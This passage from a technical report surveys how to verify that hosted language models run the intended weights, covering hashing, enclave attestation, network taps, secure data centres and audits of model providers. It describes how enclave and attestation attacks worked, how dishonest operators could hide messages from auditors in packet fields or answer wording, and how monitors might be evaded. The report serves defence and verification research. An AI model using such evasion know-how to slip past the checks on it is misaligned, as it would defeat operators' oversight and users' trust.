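The remedy is to split the weights into pieces, hash them in parallel and combine the results in a Merkle tree, as Sable does for its commitments. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel do this on the GPU. They claim it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than a terabyte per second. According to figures in the same paper, that is about as fast as a GPU can read its memory, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

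Hashing the weights on the GPU also detects changes an attacker makes while they are being copied from the main processor, which a hash computed before the copy would miss. But the hashing program must itself be trustworthy, and Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation of their check as a future capability that depends on a new Intel feature. Without that attestation, compromised software could still report the hash of the original weights.

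If hashing becomes fast enough, the server could repeat it while the model is running. One of Spoczynski and Melara's example commands sets an interval of 30 seconds. Repeated hashing would detect a lasting change to the weights in memory, but not a change to the calculation code like the one in the GPUBreach experiment.

### Measured overhead on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia measured how much throughput per GPU fell when it turned on confidential computing mode on an HGX B300, a server board with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs. It ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with 8-bit weights on SGLang, in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. Each answer had 1,024 tokens. The table shows the results.

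| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Nvidia describes performance as "nearly identical (up to 98%)", which matches the better results. In the worst case, the server kept 92.5% of its throughput. Even that loss is very small compared with the overhead of a proof.

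Nvidia attributes the loss mainly to the extra work of encrypting and launching each task on the GPU, and says that the loss is smaller for larger tasks. This fits the generally lower losses with long prompts, but it doesn't explain why the loss with short prompts grew as the number of requests rose from 4 to 128, since more requests should also mean larger tasks.

Nvidia's test has other limitations. Nvidia says it measured the delay before the first token, which users notice most, but the published table omits it. The test also used recent changes to SGLang and another program that reduce the overhead, so operators with older software may lose more performance. Nvidia ran the baseline without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a fully tuned unprotected server might have been faster.

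All these figures come from the company that sells the hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, independently examines whether security reduces efficiency, but only for a private chat system on the older H100. Its results would not settle the question for a server with several B300s.

### Memory size and models on several servers

Enclaves were once far too small for a language model. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain that Intel's enclaves on personal computers supported 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. Supporting that much memory in current server enclaves meant giving up the older design's ability to detect changes to the encrypted memory, including an attacker restoring old contents. This is a serious loss for tamper-evidence, although an attacker needs access to the memory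 hardware to exploit it.

Nvidia's protection covers up to eight GPUs in one server and encrypts the links between them. The model in its benchmark has about 400 gigabytes of weights and fits easily on eight GPUs. Models too large for eight GPUs need several servers, as do services that process the prompt on one machine and generate the answer on another. Each server would need its own attestation, and the servers would have to encrypt and authenticate everything they sent to each other, including the key-value caches. Nvidia's benchmark does not measure this overhead, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of links between accelerators from the scope of their paper.

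### Attacks with control of the host software

An enclave is meant to withstand an attacker who controls all the other software on the server. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that AMD's version, SEV-SNP, did not. Their attacker controls the boot firmware and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, but has no physical access to the hardware. An intruder might gain this control by taking over a baseboard management controller, which can update the boot firmware on many servers.

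SEV-SNP relies on a security processor inside the main chip. When the server starts, the security processor fills in a table in main memory that determines who may access each part of a protected virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious boot firmware could misdirect these writes so that they never reached the table. The security processor did not detect this and reported a successful start.

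The hypervisor could then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines, and the researchers could forge attestation reports. They could also turn on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, and nothing inside the machine revealed the change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time.

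On a server with AMD processors, the decrypted weights and the inference program pass through the kind of virtual machine that Schlüter and colleagues attacked on their way to the GPU. An attacker who can write to that machine's memory could alter either one, and the GPU would receive the altered version over a properly encrypted connection. Schlüter and colleagues did not attack a language model.

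AMD accepted the finding, which the researchers had reported in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for its main server processors, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The public learned of the flaw on 14 April 2026. For several months, a customer could have correctly checked a report from a vulnerable server and still had no protection. The advisory now gives the minimum firmware version a verifier should accept for each processor, so the fix helps only if the verifier enforces that minimum.

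AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and counts only an effect on integrity, although the researchers could also read protected memory. The advisory is unclear about which chips are vulnerable. Its description mentions some products based on Zen 5, the newest AMD processor design listed, but its table also includes fixes for the two previous generations. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5.

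AMD's processors have had other flaws. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes an earlier one, published in October 2025, that let an administrator write to the same table while the security processor was setting it up. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor write values of their choice to memory. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues attacked a different part of the processor to interfere with a program running in a protected virtual machine. According to AMD's bulletin on stack-pointer corruption, which appears to cover the same flaw, the company released microcode fixes in July 2025.

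The ETH Zurich group behind two of these attacks gives a general explanation in *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*. AMD designed the connections inside its chips when everyone trusted the boot firmware to configure them. Under SEV-SNP, that firmware was no longer trusted but could still change the configuration. The group doubts that anyone can test every possible configuration, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

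Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's processors, but gave up because Intel's method of checking the configuration is proprietary and undocumented. Their findings therefore don't show that Intel's processors are safer.

### Physical attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to the server. They use a small device, placed between a memory module and its slot, that can observe the data passing through. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the approach to newer DDR5 memory and to current enclaves from Intel and AMD. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

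The attack is possible because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise particular values and use them to work out a secret key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server. With that key they could sign a report for any machine, including one without an enclave. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says that one of their forged reports contained meaningless measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

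The researchers also got past Nvidia's attestation without compromising the GPU itself. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran the workload with no protection. One application they tested was an interface for a language model. A customer of such a service would have seen valid reports from both the processor and the GPU.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) places such physical attacks outside the company's threat model. AMD takes the same position. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They report no response from Nvidia.

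The manufacturers' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre's physical security, but it limits the protection enclaves can offer. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its own machines compute. The provider also has the easiest physical access to those machines.

AMD has been willing to fix a physical attack when firmware could help. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, concerns an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD also considers this attack outside its threat model, but it provided mitigations.

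An employee or contractor who can open a server is an obvious danger to an honest operator. Outsiders are a danger too, because an extracted key works anywhere. An intruder could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use that key to sign false reports for a compromised machine in the operator's data centre. Chuang and colleagues mention that some services are adopting a defence against this, accepting reports only from listed processors in secure locations. An operator can do this easily because it knows which processors it owns. The attacker would then need a key from one of the listed machines.

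### Diverted connections

A genuine attestation report does little to protect a user whose data goes to a different machine. Many services combine attestation with TLS, so the client checks the server's report while setting up an encrypted connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker could divert such a connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of a report in The Register. In this attack, the client verifies a legitimate server but unknowingly encrypts its data to a malicious one.

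The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The vulnerability, which is rated high severity, affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, now includes formal verification in its work on attested connections. SC Media does not report how Meta or Edgeless Systems responded.

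The problem resembles the one with the borrowed GPU report. A report identifies the software but not where it runs, so a report from one machine can be mistaken for evidence about another.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement that might help, in which the client encrypts the prompt with the public key in the attestation report and only the enclave has the matching private key. If an attacker diverted the prompt, the wrong machine could not read it unless that key had leaked. If the enclave signed its answer, the signature would likewise let the client detect a substitute. SC Media doesn't say whether the seven methods included anything like this, so the arrangement needs testing before anyone relies on it.

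### Anthropic and Irregular's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper is mainly about protecting model weights from theft and user data from exposure. As Irregular explains, the think tank RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for its two highest security levels, which are meant to resist attackers such as states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model covers the integrity of the code in the enclave and the confidentiality of the data. Their design is not meant to detect wrong answers, but parts of it help with that.

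Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the system the company was building. Most of the inference server stays outside the protected area, so engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. To the rest of the server, the loader looks like an accelerator that accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

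An intruder in the unprotected part could not read a prompt or run a modified calculation program. A small loader has fewer bugs to exploit. Anthropic says its confidentiality requirements would be met whatever the rest of the system did, but it makes no such claim about the correctness of answers. The unprotected part still sends the requests that drive the accelerator, so an intruder there might run approved programs in the wrong order or with the wrong settings. This could change an answer without revealing any data. To rule this out, the loader would have to check the whole sequence of calls.

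The prompt is also readable on a second machine, the API server, which turns the text into tokens and handles most of the request logic. Anthropic considers the server's security equally important but does not describe it in the post.

Much depends on the key server, because anyone who can change its rules can obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

- A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the operator's cloud account could grant themselves access with a simple change to the rules.
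- A key server on the operator's own machine avoids this risk. The operator then has to build it securely and make it check attestation reports correctly, which is difficult.
- A key server inside the enclave keeps the key from ever leaving the protected area, but some current enclaves lack the permanent storage this requires.

Software could be malicious before anyone measures it. If an attacker compromises the build system and the operator takes the reference measurement from the resulting program, the attestation report will match that measurement. The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs.

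Old loader versions are also a risk. If the operator withdraws a loader because of a security flaw but the key server still accepts it, an attacker can start that loader, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The key server's list of approved measurements must therefore be as current as the list of model commitments that a proof verifier needs.

The design has a large gap, which Anthropic acknowledges. When it published the post in June 2025, the features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not well established, so it planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor would not need a flaw like Fabricked. Nvidia's newer GPUs could narrow this gap, but Anthropic also uses other accelerators. It urged hardware designers to build confidential computing into their chips. It described the work as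 early and did not commit to any product. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an academic system for serving language models in commercially available enclaves, calls Anthropic's design high-level.

### Attackers that attestation detects

Attestation is best at detecting changes made before the model starts. After that, the protection is mostly preventive, and an attacker who gets past it leaves no trace in the report. The table assumes an honest operator that checks reports correctly.

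| Attacker | Does attestation reveal the attack? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder who installs modified inference software and restarts the server | Yes, because the measurements differ and the server gets no key | Reference measurements from a clean, reproducible build |
| Intruder who replaces the stored weights | Only if the enclave checks them | A load-time hash compared with a signed commitment |
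| Intruder who alters the prompt or a document before it reaches the enclave | No | Encryption or signatures at the source |
| Intruder who exploits a bug in the attested program | No | A small program, and recomputation |
| Intruder who controls the hypervisor and boot firmware | No, if the enclave has a flaw like Fabricked | A strict minimum firmware version |
| Outsider with a key from a server they bought | No, if the verifier accepts any genuine chip | A list of permitted processors |
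| Insider with access to the memory hardware | No, and the insider may be able to forge reports | Physical security, and recomputation elsewhere |
| Attacker who diverts the connection | Not reliably | Answers signed with a key from the enclave |

The operator also depends on isolation to stop bit flips and attacks through management hardware. The enclave may block them, but if one succeeded after start-up, the attestation report would still look normal.

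Recomputation covers many of these gaps because it checks the answer rather than the server's report. An insider who forges a perfect report for an altered server still cannot make its wrong answers match those from a clean machine elsewhere. Since attestation adds so little overhead, an operator could use it on every server and recompute only selected answers.

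## Designs for data centres whose computation can be checked

An operator that recomputes selected answers needs an accurate record of what each server received and sent, but a compromised server can falsify its own record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the record from the traffic on the network cables instead. Other researchers want to build data centres that intruders cannot get into, or to extend attestation from single chips to a whole site. So far these designs exist only on paper, although many of the components are already on sale.

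### Hashes taken from the network cables

Cankaya and colleagues' design puts a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on every cable between a cluster of AI servers and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to an auditor. The hashes serve as commitments, so the auditor can later pick one and demand the original data behind it.

Like Cankaya's method for exact reruns, the design is for international agreements on AI. Here the auditor may also work for a rival state that wants to steal the model. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the later stages, in which isolated machines rerun the sampled work. If the hospital's operator used both designs, the nurse's question would be handled like this:

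1. The question arrives encrypted. A gateway decrypts it and passes it on towards the cluster.
2. On the cable behind the gateway, a tap hashes the packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It does not interpret them, so one hash may cover parts of several users' traffic.
3. The server runs the model, and the tap hashes the answer on its way out.
4. The hashes go to the auditor over a separate optical fibre. A splitter in this fibre gives the operator a copy, so it can check that the tap sent nothing except correct hashes.
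5. The operator stores the original traffic, the settings needed to rerun the model (such as batch sizes), and a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request.
6. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to an isolated area inside the data centre, where at least three small clusters from different suppliers receive identical copies.
7. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model and compares the answers.
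8. If the clusters agree, they release a short verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves the area and the two sides investigate.

An attacker who has altered the weights can still make the server answer "home", but the tap hashes that answer, and rerunning the request with the original weights produces "hospital". The attacker could not hide this mismatch by writing "hospital" in the server's log, because traffic rebuilt from the log would not match the tap's hash.

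The tap's records cannot reveal changes made between the tap and the hospital. An intruder in the gateway could change "hospital" to "home" after the answer has passed the tap, and the rerun would still match the recorded answer. The intruder could also change the nurse's question before it reached the tap. To detect either change, the hospital would have to keep its own hashes of what it sent and received, or check a signature made behind the tap.

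### Trust and physical inspection

Neither side in these designs trusts chips made by the other. Cankaya mentions researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical doping of its transistors, a change that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

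The only parts that both sides trust are therefore ones that contain no logic, such as optical splitters. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Each side supplies its own chips for everything else and uses the splitters to check the other's output.

Rerunning a large model takes fast, complicated hardware that is hard to secure. Cankaya proposes letting a small trusted device control an untrusted GPU. The device sends the GPU the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, and compares the results itself, so a compromised GPU cannot simply return the expected answer. The design still needs a clean copy of the weights from a separate source.

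A dishonest operator could also hide messages in the traffic, for example in port numbers, which software can choose freely. The tap therefore contains an active warden, a device that overwrites such fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two.

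The warden cannot remove messages hidden in the wording of answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Rinberg and colleagues' measurements that about 0.1 bits per token could still get out this way. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is mainly a risk of theft, and exact reruns would largely remove it.

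All of this depends on physical security. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor:

- who enters the data centre and which devices they touch
- the cabling of the taps
- the perimeter of the site
- unusual radio or sound signals from the servers.

Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and check who made each device. Above all, they have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypasses the taps. This check would have to cover the separate network that administrators use to reach management hardware, since Eclypsium's attack came through such hardware.

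### Taps for an honest operator

An operator that only wants to catch intruders could use a much simpler version. The operator can own the taps and the checking machine, so it does not need splitters or jointly chosen random numbers. The taps still have to be out of the intruder's reach. Cankaya recommends taps with fixed circuits and no software, which leave an attacker on the network very little to exploit.

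A secret link out of the building is also less of a problem. An intruder could use it to send unrecorded commands, but the false answer still has to reach the nurse. The tap hashes any answer sent over the normal route. If the intruder instead diverts the question to a machine elsewhere, the hospital receives an answer that the tap never recorded.

Random audits after the event deter an intruder less than they deter a state that has signed a treaty. They work best against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The state has a lot to lose from a single failed audit, but an intruder who alters one medical answer from abroad and then disappears may not care whether the operator finds out a month later.

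Cankaya also suggests an optional check on the servers' memory. The auditor asks for randomly chosen parts of the data that a server is supposed to hold and times the reply. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test, run over a network, can tell one server's memory from another's.

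If applied to model weights, the test would reveal a server that had loaded a different model, but it would be much weaker at detecting a small change. An attacker who altered a thousand weights could keep the original values in a few kilobytes of spare memory and use them to answer the auditor.

### Cost and state of development

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed to record the output of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second. Streaming services often send each token in its own message of about 200 bytes, so a year of output would take up about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This cost leaves out the machines and electricity to run the drives, but the estimate also assumes no compression and very wasteful messages, so the real amount of data could be far smaller.

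With one hash per token, the auditor would have to store another 200 petabytes. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would reduce this to about 1.3 petabytes. It would also protect users' privacy, because an auditor with one hash per token could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in advance and match these against the stored hashes to work out the answers. But with larger groups, checking one user's 50-token answer could mean rerunning other users' requests too.

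Most of the individual parts exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 programmable devices to tap and timestamp trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a network switch, and Cankaya and colleagues say such devices can handle 100 gigabits a second.

The complete tap does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya considers an active warden with fixed circuits necessary for a treaty, but nobody has built one.

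Besides users' questions and the model's answers, data-centre cables carry file transfers, administrators' sessions and messages that coordinate the servers. Cankaya wants almost all outgoing traffic to be reproducible from what went in, but asks other engineers how feasible this is. His other open problems include how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. He published the working paper as a draft to attract criticism, so it is better read as a research plan than as a finished specification.

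### RAND's secure inference data centres

The tap design is meant to detect tampering with a server after it has happened. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead describes sites that would be built specifically to run trained models and keep attackers out. They would meet Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations.

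RAND's design has three main elements. The first is strict partitioning, which divides the system so that a break-in in one part does not give access to the others.

Data diodes, the second element, are links that physically carry data in only one direction. In an example from Cankaya's paper, one end has only a laser and the other has only a receiver. A service could use one diode for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. An attacker who took over the machine that receives the answers could not send commands back along the same link.

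The third element is formally verifying the protocols that connect the partitions, which means proving mathematically that their design meets its specification. RAND limits the components to a minimal set of purpose-built features, and simpler designs are easier to verify.

A site like this should block several of the attacks described earlier. Fixed software would keep out strangers' programs, such as the one used in GPUHammer, and partitioning could remove the network route that Eclypsium's attack needs.

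But a diode does not block malicious questions. A formal proof covers only the design, so it would not reveal an error in the specification or a chip that the manufacturer had secretly altered. If an insider changed the weights, neither partitioning nor diodes would show the hospital that its answer was wrong. To detect that, the site would still need to check the output, for example by recomputing it or requiring a proof that it was computed correctly.

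To provide this protection, the design limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions make it unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The restrictions would be awkward for the hospital if its model had to fetch blood tests or search guidelines that change every week. They would also be hard for a commercial operator to accept. Anthropic's design, for example, lets engineers frequently change most of the inference server.

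RAND says operators can build these data centres today with proven technology, but recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist physical tampering by states needs another 18 months to four years of development. It adds that FIPS 140-3, a current standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. Both sources could be right, because RAND's restrictions on physical access may make up for hardware that cannot yet resist such tampering.

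An operator could combine prevention with detection. A site with few external links needs few taps, and fixed software makes exact reruns easier because fewer conditions change. A data diode could carry copies of the traffic to the checking machine without letting an intruder on the servers receive anything from it.

### Attestation of a whole site

An attestation report doesn't record who has opened the server, so it gives no warning of physical attacks like TEE.fail. In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) suggests a system that could help by linking the reports from all of a site's chips with tamper-evident security cameras and verifiable records of who entered.

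An outside auditor could then check both the servers' software and their physical surroundings. For example, a processor's report would be more convincing if the entry log and cameras showed that nobody had touched the machine since it was installed. Aarne thinks AI companies could use such evidence to show regulators at any moment that they meet security requirements. They could also prove facts about a model, such as its general architecture, without revealing its weights.

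Existing attestation tools are fragmented. Aarne says developers still have to work out protocols to connect them and technology for physical security. He considers precise standards just as important, because governments cannot require or negotiate over something nobody has defined.

A signature on a camera's recording can show that nobody edited it afterwards, but not that the camera had a clear view or that a server was intact when it arrived. Cameras would also miss an intruder who came in over the network. Even a perfect record of the site would describe only the conditions under which the model ran, so the hospital would still have no direct evidence that a particular answer was correct.

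### What standards ask for

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that run AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the platform must support secure boot and must not allow remote access to accounts with full administrator rights. It should isolate customers who share an accelerator, protect models while they are stored, transmitted and running, and detect attacks on inference. It should also protect its AI logs from alteration or deletion.

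The specification also provides for a Model Bill of Materials, a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. This could help an operator show that it had loaded the right model. Help Net Security describes no requirement for evidence about individual outputs. The closest requirements are for secure logs and for detecting attacks on inference, but a protected log is not enough by itself to detect a wrong answer.

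In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft covers access, management, computation and data storage, and is voluntary for private companies. It therefore doesn't oblige them to provide evidence about individual outputs. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. Mondaq thinks the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

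## What deployed systems sign, check and have caught

A few companies have started producing evidence about individual answers, although the new standards do not appear to require it. Anthropic signs the tokens that pass through its own systems. Tinfoil lets customers check which weights a server loaded. Researchers have also tested other companies' services from outside. Between them, they have reported one harmless glitch, many differences in configuration and at least one substituted model, but no intruder.

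### Anthropic's inference verification

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public security goals, most of them with deadlines. The version of 19 February 2026 listed several possible long-shot research projects, including a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, but did not mention checking outputs. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, the company added a goal on 2 April to build a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. This technique signs a model's outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. Anthropic expected that very sophisticated attackers might one day break in and modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals.

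Anthropic lists the goal as completed on 30 September and described the result on 19 October. The prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which "has already caught one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

The same update renamed the project "inference verification". Anthropic says it always aimed for high assurance in the integrity of its token stream, which can be achieved in several ways, and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The change is reasonable, since recomputation or attestation could serve the same purpose as a cryptographic proof with much less computation. But the finished prototype may give a weaker guarantee than "provable" implied. A later passage of the roadmap still uses the old name.

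Anthropic has not disclosed which method the prototype uses, what share of outputs it checks, how often it raises a false alarm or what it costs. The company's published research covers all three approaches, so it doesn't show which one the prototype uses. Anthropic developed the FlashProve proof system and designed a confidential inference system, and one of its employees co-wrote the two papers on rerunning a model with a shared seed. Anthropic says it leaves details out of the public roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the complete version. None of the remaining dated goals is specifically about inference verification, so the public has no deadline for anything beyond a prototype.

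A second project concerned isolated networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had done little on physical security in that project, but added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security because it is building more data centres of its own.

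### What internal signatures can detect

Signatures between a company's own machines can reveal that a message was altered on the way, whether by an intruder without the key, faulty memory or a buggy program. Anthropic does not say whether its signatures also cover the request and the order of the pieces, as AEX's do.

A signature check will pass an answer that was already wrong when the server signed it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a 2025 bug in Anthropic's inference service that systematically prevented the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Signatures on those tokens would have been valid. Even a check that the right weights were running might have missed the bug, because the fault was in the sampling. Rerunning the sampling with the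 same seed would very probably have revealed it.

Anthropic mentions only internal traffic and does not say that customers receive signatures, so the scheme may not cover changes made between its systems and the customer. Signing could still support the weight check, in which a trusted machine reruns recorded answers, by making the record harder to falsify.

The glitch is modest evidence that the system works, because it shows that the signatures can reveal a real fault and that someone investigates when they do. But the fault was accidental, whereas an attacker would try to avoid detection, and Anthropic does not explain how it established that the fault was benign. A better test would be to alter tokens and weights deliberately and publish the share that the system caught. Anthropic reports figures of this kind for a different defence in the same update, where its automated attacks on the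 filters that block questions about biological weapons matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.

### Weights that customers can check

Tinfoil runs models in enclaves and describes its checking tool, Modelwrap, in a blog post (Tinfoil, 2026). Ordinary attestation may not identify the weights, because the server loads them after start-up. Modelwrap puts a hash of the weights into the start-up configuration, so the attestation report covers them too.

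The tool downloads a stated version of a model from Hugging Face, a public library of open models, and packs it into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree, which reduces them to a single 32-byte root hash. Tinfoil passes this hash to the operating system when the enclave starts. A Linux component, dm-verity, then checks every block that the inference program reads from the disk. It hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and returns an error if the result does not match the root hash. The inference program needs no changes. Android phones have used the same method to protect their system files since 2013.

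The tree stays small because each hash above the bottom level covers 128 hashes below it. For Kimi K2, whose files take up 554 gigabytes, any block is four steps from the root, and the tree adds about 0.8% to the storage. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to prepare that image, which it has to do only once. In its worst-case test, a server took about 80% longer to read the weights from the disk. Once the weights are loaded, the model runs at full speed.

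The customer's software can compare the root hash in the attestation report with the one it expects on each request. Anyone can run Modelwrap on an open model and should get the same hash. If the weights are private, the owner packs them, and customers can verify only that the model has not changed since it was packed.

Modelwrap would stop an intruder who replaced the weights file, or who controlled the hypervisor and altered the disk after start-up. But Tinfoil notes that dm-verity no longer checks the weights once they are in GPU memory. The customer can check the report on every request, but it would not reveal a change made to the weights after they were loaded into that memory, as in the hospital example.

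Tinfoil, which sells the service, says it has seen no other inference provider offer such a strong guarantee. Its post doesn't mention an independent review or any attack that Modelwrap has caught.

### Audits of model providers

Most customers get no attestation report and can check only the model's answers. An auditor can ask a hosted model and a reference model the same questions, then use a statistical test to judge whether the answers come from the same model.

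In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Groq and Perplexity (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). The models continued passages from Wikipedia, and the smaller ones also did coding and chat tasks. For comparison, the researchers ran Meta's published weights themselves at two levels of numerical precision. They flagged an endpoint, meaning one company's version of one model, only if its answers differed from both. They flagged all of Perplexity's endpoints, and Amazon had the next most flagged. The answers from one of Perplexity's models differed from those of Meta's original about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

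Two more recent audits used OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models' answers to such requests are not very random, and the most common answers differ from model to model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, spent $7.20 on an audit that asked 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", four times each, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models.

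| Audit | What it tested | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models | Meta's published weights | 11 deviated (35%) |
| Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025 | Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B | Their own copy of the model | Two were close to their advertised settings; three deviated more |
| Bruckner, July 2026 | 34 pairs of providers offering the same model | The other provider in the pair | 10 pairs differed about as much as different models do (29%) |
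| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 endpoints for 13 open models | Profiles of 94 models, and other providers of the same model | 4 resembled a different model (4%); 22 differed from other providers (23%) |

The fall from 35% to 4% does not show that providers have become more reliable, because the two percentages measure different things. Gao and colleagues looked for any difference from Meta's weights, while Parikh's 4% includes only endpoints that resembled another model more than the advertised one.

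The tests are also sometimes wrong. With its threshold set so that the two error rates are equal, Bruckner's method rejects 7.3% of honest claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. At that threshold, an auditor who tested 96 honest endpoints would wrongly accuse about seven of them.

A single company's results can also change. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B failed the coding test in 2024 but was the closest to the reference in 2025. DeepInfra's version of the same model passed in 2024 and deviated in 2025.

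### Causes of the deviations

Saving money is one likely cause, because quantised weights need less memory and so let a provider serve the same model more cheaply. Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Fireworks said it reused answers for similar requests, and Together said it quantised models but still passed every test. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together and that the company did not see the results before publication.

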